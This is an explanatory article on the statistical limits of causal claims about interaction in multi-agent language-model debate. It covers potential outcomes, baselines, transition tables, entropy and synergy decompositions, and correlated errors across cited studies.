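# Causal claims about interaction in multi-agent AI systems: the limits of observational evidence and the experiments that go further

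## Agents, peers and causal effects

A multi-agent system of language models is a set of models, often copies of a single one, that work on the same task and read some of what the others write. In multi-agent debate, a widely studied form, each copy answers a question alone, reads the others' answers and then answers again. These groups often end with more accurate or more uniform answers than they began with. Attributing the change to the exchange is a causal claim, because it implies that the same agents would have done worse if they had not read one another's output, and a record of the run doesn't show what they would have done. Whether anyone can support the claim depends on how they define the effect and what data they have, and statistics has established terms for both.

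### One question, three copies

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the debate procedure, used mainly with three agents and two rounds. In one example, each of the six faces of a cube has a positive integer on it. Each corner is given the product of the three faces that meet there, and the eight corner values add up to 1001. The agents must choose the sum of the six face values from four options: 18 (A), 13 (B), 1001 (C) and 31 (D). The answer is D, because the corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31. Three copies of a ChatGPT model first answered A, C and D, so a vote would have ended in a three-way tie. Each copy then received the other two solutions with a request to update its response, and all three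 answered D.

The receiver is the agent that began with A, and its peers are the other two agents. Its first answer is the one it gave before it saw any peer's response, and a run is one complete execution, from first answers to vote. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used the same design with three open-weight models in turn, forming each group from three copies of one model. In every round after the first answers, each agent receives the question, its own previous response and the previous responses of both peers, and the group's decision is the majority answer. They warn that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed a model's decision. Either persuasion or chance could have produced the transcript of the cube run, in which the receiver read a solution ending in D and then wrote D.

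The three copies had the same weights and received the same question, so their first answers differed by chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a study of repeated multiple-choice tests, explains that the model computes a probability for every possible token at each step, and the software makes a weighted random choice among them. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. High values make the probabilities more even, while values near zero make the software almost always choose the most likely token. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Batra and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. With these settings, one different token early in the algebra can lead to a different final answer.

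Commercial interfaces still return differing outputs when the temperature is set to zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) therefore separates randomness by design from randomness in the implementation. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put each of 198 hard science questions to GPT-4o three times, in identical, isolated calls at temperature 0. Of the pairs of answers to the same question, 22.4% disagreed. So the receiver's move from A to D may have been a fresh draw that would have come out as D even without a peer.

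### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Let Y be 1 if the receiver's revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write Y(m) for the value that Y takes if the receiver reads the message m, which in the cube run consists of the two peer solutions ending in C and D. Write Y(none) for the value that Y takes if the receiver answers again under the same instructions but reads nothing from its peers. Statisticians call these values potential outcomes, and the interaction effect for this receiver on this question is their difference, Y(m) − Y(none). There are four possible cases:

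| Y(none) | Y(m) | Effect | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | the message produced a right answer |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | right with or without the message |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong with or without the message |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | the message cost the receiver a right answer |

In the cube run the receiver read m and was right, so Y(m) = 1. This assumes consistency, meaning that the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome for the condition that actually occurred. Y(none) is missing, so the effect could be +1 or 0. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. He also stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another condition. "The peers helped" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternative to reading them.

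Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit stays the same and try both conditions in turn, as people do when they flick a switch and conclude that it controls the light. This requires that the first trial doesn't affect the second, which is rarely plausible for human patients but nearly always is for language models. A researcher can restore the question and the receiver's first answer exactly, then call the model once with the message and once without, carrying no memory between calls. Sampling undermines the inference, however. Holland noted that flicking the switch proves little if the light has already been going on and off for no apparent reason, and a sampled model can similarly change its answer when its input stays the same.

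His other solution is to estimate an average effect over many units, E[Y(m)] − E[Y(none)], instead of the effect on a single one, where E stands for the mean. This suits sampled models well. In Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), potential outcomes can be probabilities instead of fixed values, as with a patient who has a 90% chance of dying if treated and a 10% chance if not. Similarly, the receiver has a probability p(m) of being right after reading m and a probability p(none) of being right without it, and repeated calls can estimate each.

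An average effect can hide differences between individual effects. The textbook describes a hypothetical family of twenty in which ten would die if all had a heart transplant and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, yet the operation would kill six members and save six others. A debate that corrects as many answers as it makes wrong likewise has an average effect of zero.

A well-measured average effect also does not show whether the peers changed the outcome of a particular run. Suppose p(none) is 0.4 and p(m) is 0.8, so that the message raises the receiver's chance of being right by 40 percentage points. Among runs with the message that end right, the share in which the receiver would have been wrong without it could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of three formal frameworks, separates interventional questions,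 about what a treatment does across a population, from counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. Answers to counterfactual questions depend on how the two potential outcomes vary together, which even a randomized experiment does not reveal. It is therefore easier to establish that reading peers' messages raises accuracy than that the peers corrected a particular answer.

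### From the estimand to the data

The estimand is the causal quantity a study sets out to measure. For the cube example, it has to specify whose outcome counts (the receiver's answer or the group's vote), which questions enter the average, what the message contains and what the alternative is. Studies differ on all four. For example, Hao and colleagues asked agents to answer again only where their first answers disagreed, which happened on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, kept questions on which at least one of three agents was initially wrong. Both choices are legitimate, but the resulting averages may differ because they cover different sets of questions.

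The treatment must be defined with the same care, because two studies can both report the effect of "seeing peer answers" after giving their receivers different things to read. Li and colleagues have one condition in which the receiver sees only a peer's final answer and another in which it sees the full reasoning. The wording around the message also matters. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that told agents to base their update on the others' opinions with one that offered those opinions as additional advice, and the choice of prompt changed how long the agents kept disagreeing.

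Once the estimand is precise, the next question is whether it is identified, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it. Imagine a log of 1,000 runs like the one with the cube. The receiver read its peers' messages in every run and ended up right in 700, so the log gives E[Y(m)] as 0.7. Because the log has no runs without peer messages, E[Y(none)] could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average interaction effect anywhere between −0.3 and +0.7. A million more runs of the same kind would not narrow that range. The accuracy of the receiver's first answers cannot substitute for E[Y(none)] either, since Y(none) refers to a second attempt, which can differ from the first.

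Randomization fills this gap. Before the receiver's second call, the researcher tosses a coin. On heads, the receiver reads the peers' solutions before answering again; on tails, it answers again without them. The toss doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question or the quality of the first answer, so the two groups of runs should differ only in the message, apart from chance. The groups could then be swapped without changing the expected results, a property that Hernán and Robins call exchangeability. The share of right answers after heads estimates E[Y(m)], and the share after tails estimates E[Y(none)]. With software, a researcher can also run both conditions from the same saved first answers, as Li and colleagues do. Apart from the message, the conditions then differ only by chance in how the second answers are sampled.

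Without random assignment, by a coin flip or something equivalent, confounders can distort the comparison. A confounder is a common cause of two quantities that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. In debate logs, the obvious one is question difficulty. Suppose receivers ignore their peers completely, and every agent is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on the hard half. Receivers will then be right in 75% of the cases where the peer was right and 37.5% of the cases where the peer was wrong, a gap due entirely to question difficulty.

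The gap disappears when we compare easy questions only with easy ones and hard questions only with hard ones. In general, if L stands for the confounders and A indicates whether the receiver got the treatment, the average effect equals the difference E(Y | A = 1, L) − E(Y | A = 0, L), averaged over the distribution of L. This holds only if L contains every confounder that matters. Hernán and Robins emphasize that no amount of data can verify that condition, because checking it would require the missing outcomes.

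The formula also requires overlap, or positivity, meaning that every condition must be possible for every kind of question in the study. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) explains that overlap fails when some feature of a case makes its treatment nearly certain. This happens easily in debate systems. If a system starts an exchange only when the first answers disagree, its log has no data on the effect of reading peers' answers when all three copies agree from the start. And if a question is so easy that no copy misses it, no receiver in the log sees a wrong peer answer to it, so a researcher would have to write and insert one to learn its effect. Unlike hidden confounding, a lack of overlap often shows up in the data as an empty cell.

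### The causal graph

A causal graph represents these assumptions with arrows, each standing for a possible direct effect. For the cube run, arrows lead from the question and from the model (its weights, instructions and sampling settings) to each of the three first answers. No arrow connects one first answer to another, because the agents write them in isolation. The agents' errors can still coincide, because all three answers depend on the same question and the same weights. Li and colleagues note that in their own design, too, agents that work separately need not make statistically independent errors.

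All three first answers have arrows to the receiver's revised answer, because its own first answer is part of its prompt and its peers' first answers make up the message. The question and the model also have direct arrows to the revised answer, since the receiver reads the question again and computes with the same weights. In symbols, a first answer is F = f(question, model, luck), and the revised answer is R = g(question, model, own first answer, message, new luck). The vote uses the revised answers of all three agents. In longer debates, these answers also enter the next round's prompts, so what one agent reads changes the answers of others. This is called interference.

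In the graph, the effect of interest is the arrow from the message to the revised answer. Two other paths also connect them, one going back from the message to the question and then forward to the revised answer, and the other doing the same through the model. Paths that begin with an arrow into the treatment, here the message, are called backdoor paths, and they carry association that does not come from the message's influence. A researcher can remove the arrows into the message, and so close the backdoor paths, by flipping a coin to decide whether the receiver sees it or by writing it independently of the question's difficulty. Wang and colleagues state that this assumes the function g stays the same when someone sets the message from outside.

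### Four comparisons, four meanings of "benefit"

Published work uses at least four different comparisons to attribute a "benefit of interaction" to debate. The loosest compares the group's final answer with that of a single agent that answers once. *Debate or Vote* (2025) averages this baseline over five independent runs, so that it does not depend on one lucky answer. Peer influence is only one difference between the two sides. The group also has several samples instead of one, a vote that pools them, a second attempt, a new instruction and far more computation. In the experiments of Hao and colleagues, a single answer used about 700 tokens per question, and a debate among five agents with full reasoning used 7,019.

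A vote over the first answers is a stricter baseline. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines it as the most frequent answer in the initial pool, and *Debate or Vote* treats it as a debate with zero rounds. Debate and the vote then have the same number of first answers and the same pooling, but only the debaters get a second attempt. That attempt can help simply by producing an answer that the scoring program can read. Batra and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off 28–50% of one model's responses before the final answer. They raised the limit to 2,048, but unreadable answers were still most common in the first round. Counting these as wrong would have put the vote at a disadvantage, so they compared debate with voting only on questions where every relevant answer was readable.

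If the same agents answer again without seeing their peers' responses, both the debaters and the control group get a second attempt. This no-peer control goes by several names, including self-reflection, self-correction and "No Message". Li and colleagues distinguish it from keeping the first answer, which involves no revision. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the control keeps the structure of the debate prompt, including the agent's own previous answer, but omits the peer responses. Of the four baselines, it comes closest to Y(none). The "reflection" baseline of Du and colleagues is similar but uses only one agent reviewing its own work, so comparing it with a debating group also includes the effect of pooling several agents' answers. Even with a well-matched control, the debaters have more text to read, apart from any effect of what their peers wrote about the question. *The Cost of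 Consensus* therefore adds a condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, with the caveat that this text may itself supply useful arithmetic or formatting.

The last comparison gives a single agent the same computing budget as the group. *MADIAVE* (2025), a debate system that infers unstated attributes of products, ran one GPT-4o agent ten times to match two agents over five rounds, and took its majority answer. A developer can use this comparison to decide whether to use ten calls for debate or for independent attempts. It does not isolate peer influence, because the single agent generates ten fresh answers and votes over all of them, while the debaters revise their answers and end with two. Whether the budgets match also depends on the unit. Hao and colleagues used the same number of calls for re-asking and for full-reasoning debate, but the debate used 57% more tokens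 because its prompts contained the peers' solutions. Matching on tokens would give the single agent more attempts than matching on calls, which could change the apparent benefit of debate even if the peers wrote the same things.

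## Decompositions of agent outputs and what their parts mean

Even if a study never had its agents answer again without peers, researchers can still examine its records in detail, for example by decomposition, which splits an observed total, such as a change in accuracy, into parts that add up to it. Researchers usually give the parts names that suggest causes, such as "interaction" or "anchoring". The parts add up to the total whatever they are called, so researchers need separate evidence that the named causes produced them.

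### Transition tables

The simplest decomposition sorts answers by whether they were right before and after the exchange. Suppose a receiver answers 1,000 questions and is right on 600 before it reads its peers and on 650 afterwards:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The 90 changes from wrong to right are corrections, and the 40 changes from right to wrong are corruptions. The number of right answers rose by 90 − 40 = 50, which raised accuracy by 5 percentage points. In every such table the gain equals corrections minus corruptions, because the answers that stayed right count equally before and after.

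The table shows changes in both directions, which partly cancel out in the net change. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which proposes a more efficient form of debate, gives transition figures for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Under standard debate, 6.11% of all answers went from wrong to right (corrections) and 14.85% went from right to wrong (corruptions), so accuracy fell from 81.66% to 72.92%. Under the new method, corrections were about as common (6.38%) but corruptions made up only 1.13%, so accuracy rose from 81.05% to 86.30%. Nearly all of the difference between the two net changes is in the corruptions. A column headed "SC" shows 3.93% corrections and 1.75% corruptions. SC normally stands for self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the majority answer is used. If it means that here, these changes occurred without any peer message.

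*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) counted more corruptions than corrections and took this as a sign that debate can mislead agents who began with the right answer. But the count depends heavily on the agents' initial accuracy. An agent that is right on 80% of questions has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. If it loses 5% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones, corruptions make up 4% of all questions and corrections only 3%, even though the agent is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to lose a right one.

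*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares a panel's labels with those of a single reference model on the task of judging whether a source supports a statement. Where the two differed, the panel was correct in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on a second and 29.6% on a third. On another dataset, the panel's large advantage became a small disadvantage when a different model supplied the reference labels. The paper therefore calls for a single-agent control with the same model before anyone attributes a difference to debate.

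### One table, three worlds

Return to the receiver that went from 600 right answers to 650. Nobody asked it again without its peers' messages. Here are three results that such a control could have produced:

| World | Corrections without peers | Corruptions without peers | Right without peers | Right with peers | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 650 | 650 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 600 | 650 | +5 points |
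| C | 110 | 20 | 690 | 650 | −4 points |

The transition table is the same in all three worlds. In world A, a second attempt alone would have produced the whole gain. In world B, it would have produced none, and the peers' messages account for all 5 points. In world C, the receiver would have gained more from a second attempt alone, so the messages did harm even though accuracy rose.

Let Y(first) be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As before, Y(m) refers to the answer after reading the peers and Y(none) to a second answer without them. Then

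E[Y(m)] − E[Y(first)] = (E[Y(m)] − E[Y(none)]) + (E[Y(none)] − E[Y(first)]).

The left side is the observed gain of 5 points. On the right, the first bracket is the interaction effect and the second is the effect of simply asking again. The three worlds split the gain as 0 + 5, 5 + 0 and −4 + 9. The equation is exact, but it has two unknowns, and a transition table gives only their sum.

Dividing the same answers further by topic, by the receiver's confidence or by how many peers agreed with the receiver does not help, because every cell would still contain only outcomes with peer messages. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) sorts agents by whether they started in the majority or the minority and whether they were right. Agents that started in a right majority ended right more than 97% of the time with every model. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended right less often, and their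 results varied more between models. Social pressure could produce this pattern, but so could question difficulty, because a question that most agents get wrong is usually hard.

Question difficulty alone can have a large effect. Suppose three copies behave like the agents in the earlier example, which ignored their peers and were right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. On a fresh second attempt, agents that had been part of a right majority would be right 81% of the time, and agents that had been part of a wrong majority 32%. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* also regresses accuracy on the kinds of transition and concludes that success depends on overturning a wrong consensus. But a move from a wrong majority to the right answer raises accuracy by definition, whether or not a peer's argument prompted it.

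A better table compares each agent with itself in a run without communication. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, did this with twenty agents, made by combining four open-weight models with five prompting styles. The agents answered either independently or in one of four communication layouts. One was the usual two-round debate. In the hub-and-spoke layout, nineteen agents answer alone and only the hub reads their answers. Two of their five benchmarks are TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

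| Benchmark | Layout | Right alone, now wrong (share of right answers) | Wrong alone, now right (share of wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Debate | 25.60% | 11.05% |
| TruthfulQA | Hub-and-spoke | 23.12% | 6.04% |
| GSM8K | Debate | 5.86% | 54.65% |
| GSM8K | Hub-and-spoke | 6.03% | 24.85% |

Huang and colleagues call an agent "communication-regressed" if it was right in the independent run and wrong in the layout. In the hub-and-spoke rows, nineteen of the twenty agents received no messages from other agents, so their changes are differences between two independent attempts. On TruthfulQA, these agents go from right to wrong almost as often as agents under debate. Changes from wrong to right on GSM8K look more like an effect of the exchange, since they are more than twice as common under debate. This comparison is still imperfect, because debaters revise an earlier answer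 while the spokes write a new one.

### The entropy identity

Researchers also decompose totals other than accuracy. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, work with entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty about its next token. If the model gives each possible token v the probability π(v), the entropy is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v).

Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Low entropy does not guarantee accuracy. On six reasoning benchmarks, about 15% of all samples had below-median entropy and a wrong answer.

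An appendix compares average entropy per token under three conditions, using 35,660 matched pairs of single-agent and multi-agent samples from five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the first condition, a single agent answers without a role prompt. The second is the first round of a multi-agent run, after each agent has received a role. The third is the second round, after the agents have exchanged messages. The total shift then splits as follows:

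H(round 2) − H(single) = [H(round 1) − H(single)] + [H(round 2) − H(round 1)].

Zhao and colleagues call the first bracket the role-assignment shift and the second the interaction shift. The equation holds because H(round 1) is added once and subtracted once, so it would still hold with any other number in both places, even the entropy of an unrelated model. The equation's exactness is therefore no evidence that the brackets measure what their names suggest.

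The paper acknowledges this, describing the identity as an "attributional decomposition rather than a causal-identification result", because the role prompts change the state from which the interaction starts. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that entropy is 0.30 for a single agent, 0.34 with roles only and 0.20 with both roles and interaction. The identity assigns +0.04 to roles and −0.14 to interaction. Now suppose that interaction without roles gives 0.28. Adding interaction first and roles second then assigns −0.02 to interaction and −0.08 to roles. Both splits add up to −0.10, but their interaction parts differ in size and their role parts have opposite signs. Zhao and colleagues did not test interaction without roles, so we cannot tell from their data how much the order matters.

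The role-assignment part is better supported because the researchers chose the prompts and compared the same questions with and without them. Entropy differed significantly in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but the direction varied. On MMLU, entropy rose for Llama-3.1-8B and fell for Qwen3-8B, so the average difference of +0.010 describes neither model well.

The interaction part is harder to interpret. By the second round, the agents have also made a first attempt, and many of them see their own earlier text. The identity counts any effect of this as interaction. A no-peer control with the same roles would separate this effect from that of peers. The first round is also probably not free of peer influence, although the appendix describes it that way. In the paper's formal definitions, agents in the debate layout answer one after another, and each reads all earlier answers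 from the same round. The other three group layouts also pass some messages within a round.

### "Genuine improvement" and "possible anchoring"

Zhao and colleagues then label each sample by combining the change in entropy, ΔH, with the change in accuracy, Δacc:

| Entropy | Accuracy | Label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | rises | genuine improvement | 6.2% |
| falls | same or lower | possible anchoring | 83.4% |
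| rises | rises | productive exploration | "rare" |
| rises | falls | deterioration | "remaining samples" |

They conclude that interaction rarely brings genuine improvement, and that agents mostly settle on what they already believed. Neither conclusion follows from the percentages.

An answer that is already right cannot improve. If it stays right while entropy falls, it counts as possible anchoring, as the appendix acknowledges. The groups averaged about 82% accuracy on GSM8K, so a group that kept every right answer, grew more certain of it and corrected every wrong one would still have most of its GSM8K samples in the anchoring row. The same ceiling complicates comparisons between models. Suppose one model starts at 90% accuracy and fixes half its errors, while another starts at 50% and fixes a fifth of them. The first is far better at correcting itself, but its rate of genuine improvement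 is 5% and the other's is 10%. In the paper, Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate (2.9%) and Llama-3.2-3B the highest (10.1%). Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to model family, but a strong model would also score low because it has fewer errors to fix. Dividing the improvements by the number of answers that began wrong would remove this problem.

The paper also leaves unclear which change in accuracy the labels use, and therefore which one produced the 6.2% and the 83.4%. The text describes the labels as a breakdown of changes from round 1 to round 2, but the figure that introduces anchoring pairs the entropy change between rounds with the multi-agent system's accuracy minus the single agent's. Consider a question that the single agent gets wrong and the group gets right in both rounds, with entropy falling between them. This sample is possible anchoring if the labels use the change in accuracy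 between rounds, which is zero, but a genuine improvement if they use the difference from the single agent, which is positive.

The four labels also omit samples whose entropy rises while their accuracy stays the same, although unchanged accuracy is common. The two labels for falling entropy together cover 89.6% of samples. The remaining 10.4% probably include many whose accuracy didn't change, and "deterioration" would misdescribe those.

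The word "anchoring" implies that agents stick to an answer because they or their peers already gave it. A fall in entropy followed by the same answer could occur for that reason, or because an agent checked its work and found it correct. The position paper *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that falling entropy cannot distinguish a valid consensus from a loss of information. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents are not purely copying, because pure copying would lower entropy equally in every layout, whereas entropy fell in 96.8% of samples in one layout and 78.8% in another. But the layouts differ in how much each agent reads, so copying could easily produce different rates too. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues drop the qualifier and report that 83.4% of samples exhibit anchoring. They also apply causal-discovery algorithms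 to their logs, which is a separate argument with its own assumptions.

### Synergy and redundancy

Information theory offers a decomposition with no reference to right and wrong answers. Mutual information measures how much knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two agents, i and j, researchers can split the information that their current actions carry about some target T:

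I(i, j; T) = Unique(i) + Unique(j) + Redundancy + Synergy.

Suppose two agents each write 0 or 1 independently at random, and T is 1 if exactly one of them wrote 1. Neither digit alone helps predict T, but the two together determine it, so all the information about T is synergy. If instead the second agent always copies the first and T equals the first agent's digit, either digit is enough to determine T, and all the information is redundancy. Synergy is the information about a target that the agents' actions provide only when taken together, and it can be high even when the agents never interact, as in the first case.

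In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied this to a guessing game. In the main experiments, ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum must match a hidden target. The agents exchange no messages and learn after each round only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten follow the same strategy, their sum is always a multiple of ten, and the group swings back and forth around most targets. To succeed, the agents must respond differently from one another to the same feedback. In the decomposition, the target T is the pair of guesses that two agents make in the next round.

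Estimates of mutual information from short records are too high, so a positive value is weak evidence of coordination without a null comparison, the value expected without coordination. Riedl created such comparisons by shuffling the data. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within a round, which destroys any stable individual roles. Another moves short blocks of rounds to different points in time, which breaks up longer patterns between agents. A further baseline uses simulated agents that follow a fixed binary search and never coordinate.

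Which groups show synergy depends on the baseline. Groups received one of three prompts: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, or a persona plus advice to think about what the others might do. In a robustness check that sorted the guesses into three ranges and removed linear time trends, the plain and persona groups had significant synergy, but the groups advised to think about others did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead removed the behaviour predicted by the binary-search baseline, only the groups with that advice had significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second result because its baseline is stricter, and attributes the first to sparse data. Each baseline rules out one alternative explanation, so a significant result against one is little evidence against the other explanations.

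Riedl also assigned the prompts at random, with 200 groups for each version, which supports causal claims about the prompts. The advice to think about others made the groups' behaviour more predictable as a whole, and differences between the agents became more common. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three versions. Among four other models, three succeeded more often with personas alone than with personas plus the advice. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved the game in 60% of plain runs, 75% of runs with personas and 71% of runs with personas plus the advice.

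Concluding that synergy causes success requires further assumptions, because nobody randomized synergy. Run length is one confounder, because a game ends as soon as the group succeeds. Struggling groups have more rounds to develop complex patterns, which can make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy only in the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had finished before then, so Riedl used target difficulty to weight the rest and compensate for their absence. In the regression, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their combination did (p = 0.014).

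A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the prompt's effect on success passes through synergy. The estimate was 0.034, or about 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.07 (p = 0.053). Riedl calls this result marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. Although prompts were randomly assigned, a common cause of synergy and success, such as a lucky spread of early guesses, could still bias the estimate. Riedl does not claim that groups do better than single agents at this task.

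### Errors that coincide

Another decomposition asks why agents fail on the same questions. Huang and colleagues computed, for every pair of agents, how strongly their right and wrong answers correlated. Twenty agents form 190 pairs in each of four layouts. The fifth layout, a tree in which agents pass answers upward, had fifteen agents and so 105 pairs. Over five benchmarks, that makes 4,325 pairs. A linear regression then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to the correlation, in percentage points:

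| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Different models and prompting styles, no communication (baseline) | 35.40 |
| Same underlying model | +10.36 |
| Same prompting style | +0.89 |
| Chain (each agent reads all earlier ones) | +17.87 |
| Debate | +11.76 |
| Tree | +6.76 |
| Hub-and-spoke | +1.15 |

For two copies of one model with different prompting styles in a debate, the regression predicts 35.40 + 10.36 + 11.76 = 57.52. More than half of that total is the 35.40 predicted for agents with different models that never communicate, so coinciding errors are poor evidence that agents influenced one another. In the three-agent debates of Batra and colleagues, the debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, where 3 would mean that their errors were unrelated. Agents that reconsidered their answers without seeing peers were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10,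 so a good part of the dependence there also arose without any exchange.

Because the researchers chose the layouts and ran the same pool of agents in each, the layout coefficients support the causal claim that a chain or a debate makes agents' errors coincide more. They do not show that the exchange made the answers worse, and Huang and colleagues warn that the coefficients "do not measure final panel accuracy". The chain has the largest coefficient, but its agents' average accuracy was 0.6 to 5.7 points higher than in the independent run on all five benchmarks.

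The relative importance of the layout and the choice of model is less certain. The paper's table gives sharing a model a coefficient of 10.36 but an explained variance of 0.00%. These figures cannot both be right, because about a fifth of the pairs share a model and this feature varies separately from the others. The whole regression explains 29% of the variance.

### Prediction, selection and hypotheses

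Decompositions can still help someone decide which answers to distrust, since that requires only a pattern that recurs, whatever its cause. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from entropy and related features whether a group's final answer would be right. Its predictions were correct 72.6% of the time for Llama models and 79.1% for Qwen models. Those figures also need a baseline. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems where groups averaged about 25% accuracy, a rule that always predicts failure would be correct about 75% of the time. The classifiers trained for that benchmark reached about 83%.

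The same features can help choose among finished answers. Given three runs of the same system on the same question, the classifier picked the one it rated most likely to be right. Compared with a random pick, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 91.1% on GSM8K and by 0.1 to 1.7 points on five other benchmarks. The paper also reports a much larger advantage over majority voting, but its figure of 31.5% for majority voting on GSM8K cannot be right. If three runs are right 88.6% of the time on average, at least two of them must be right on at least 83% of the questions, so majority voting should score at least that high. The classifier's training data came from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

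Huang and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by estimating how far to trust each layout's answer and choosing the most trusted one. Accuracy was 67.23%, compared with 65.18% for the best fixed layout. Their estimate uses both the actual run and the matched run without communication. The matched run is necessary for a causal claim about communication, but it adds little when predicting which answers are right. Including it raised the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 81.25% to 81.89%.

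Decompositions also suggest what to test. The transition figures in *HCP-MAD* point to corruptions as the main weakness of standard debate on MMLU, and a researcher could rerun those cases without peer messages. Fan and colleagues defend factor attribution, their search for the design choices behind a system's success, against the objection that it finds only correlations. They regard it as a necessary first step that supplies the data for later causal models. Their procedure already goes further than splitting a log, because the researcher changes a design choice, reruns the system and compares it with the best single agent on the same computing budget. This experiment tests the design choice, but it doesn't show whether the content of the peers' messages made the difference.

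Zhao and colleagues likewise propose two experiments to follow up their decomposition. One would remove parts of the messages to separate the information the messages carry from social influence. The other would change entropy directly through the temperature setting while keeping everything else fixed.

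## Why answers can improve or converge without peer influence

Experiments matter because agents that never communicate can produce records much like those of a debate. They tend to get the same questions right, and a second attempt turns many of their wrong answers into right ones.

### Two agents that never communicate

Suppose two agents, A and B, separately answer 1,000 questions with the same chances of success as in the earlier examples: 90% on the easy half and 30% on the hard half. On any given question, A's luck has no bearing on B's. Both are therefore right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the easy questions, or 405 of 500, and the other expected counts follow in the same way:

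| Questions | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (500) | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Hard (500) | 45 | 105 | 105 | 245 |
| All (1,000) | 450 | 150 | 150 | 250 |

The bottom row shows the gap described earlier. A is right on 75% of the questions that B got right (450 of 600) and 37.5% of those that B got wrong (150 of 400). The gap disappears within each type of question. A is right on 90% of the easy questions whether B is right (405 of 450) or wrong (45 of 50), and on 30% of the hard ones whether B is right (45 of 150) or wrong (105 of 350). The overall gap arises because 75% of the questions that B got right are easy, compared with 12.5% of those it got wrong.

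The correlation between the two agents' correctness follows from the same numbers. Let p be the chance of a right answer on a question, with mean p̄ = 0.6. The covariance between the agents equals the variance of p, which is 0.3² = 0.09 because both types of question lie 0.3 from the mean. The variance of each agent's correctness is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. So

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)) = 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375.

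If every question had a success chance of 0.6, the agents would be just as accurate and the correlation would be zero.

Correlated errors make a vote less useful. By a standard formula, k voters with an average correlation ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.375, three agents are equivalent to 1.71 independent voters, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above 2.67. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models that evaluated texts, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent voters.

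*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately produced trading signals. In one type of market, their errors had a correlation of 0.96. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. Judging by the title, this is probably because the models nearly always predicted a rise, which would make them right or wrong at the same time.

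### One agent that answers twice

The same table describes a single agent that answers every question twice, if B's column is its first attempt and A's is a fresh second attempt. Of the 400 answers that were wrong the first time, 150 (37.5%) are right the second time. Of the 600 that were right the first time, 150 (25%) are wrong the second time, so accuracy stays at 60%.

This is regression to the mean. An answer can be wrong because the question is hard or because the agent was unlucky, and only the difficulty carries over to the next attempt. On the second attempt, therefore, 37.5% of the answers that were wrong at first are right, and 75% of those that were right at first are right again. A study that reported only the correction rate would make a procedure with no effect look useful.

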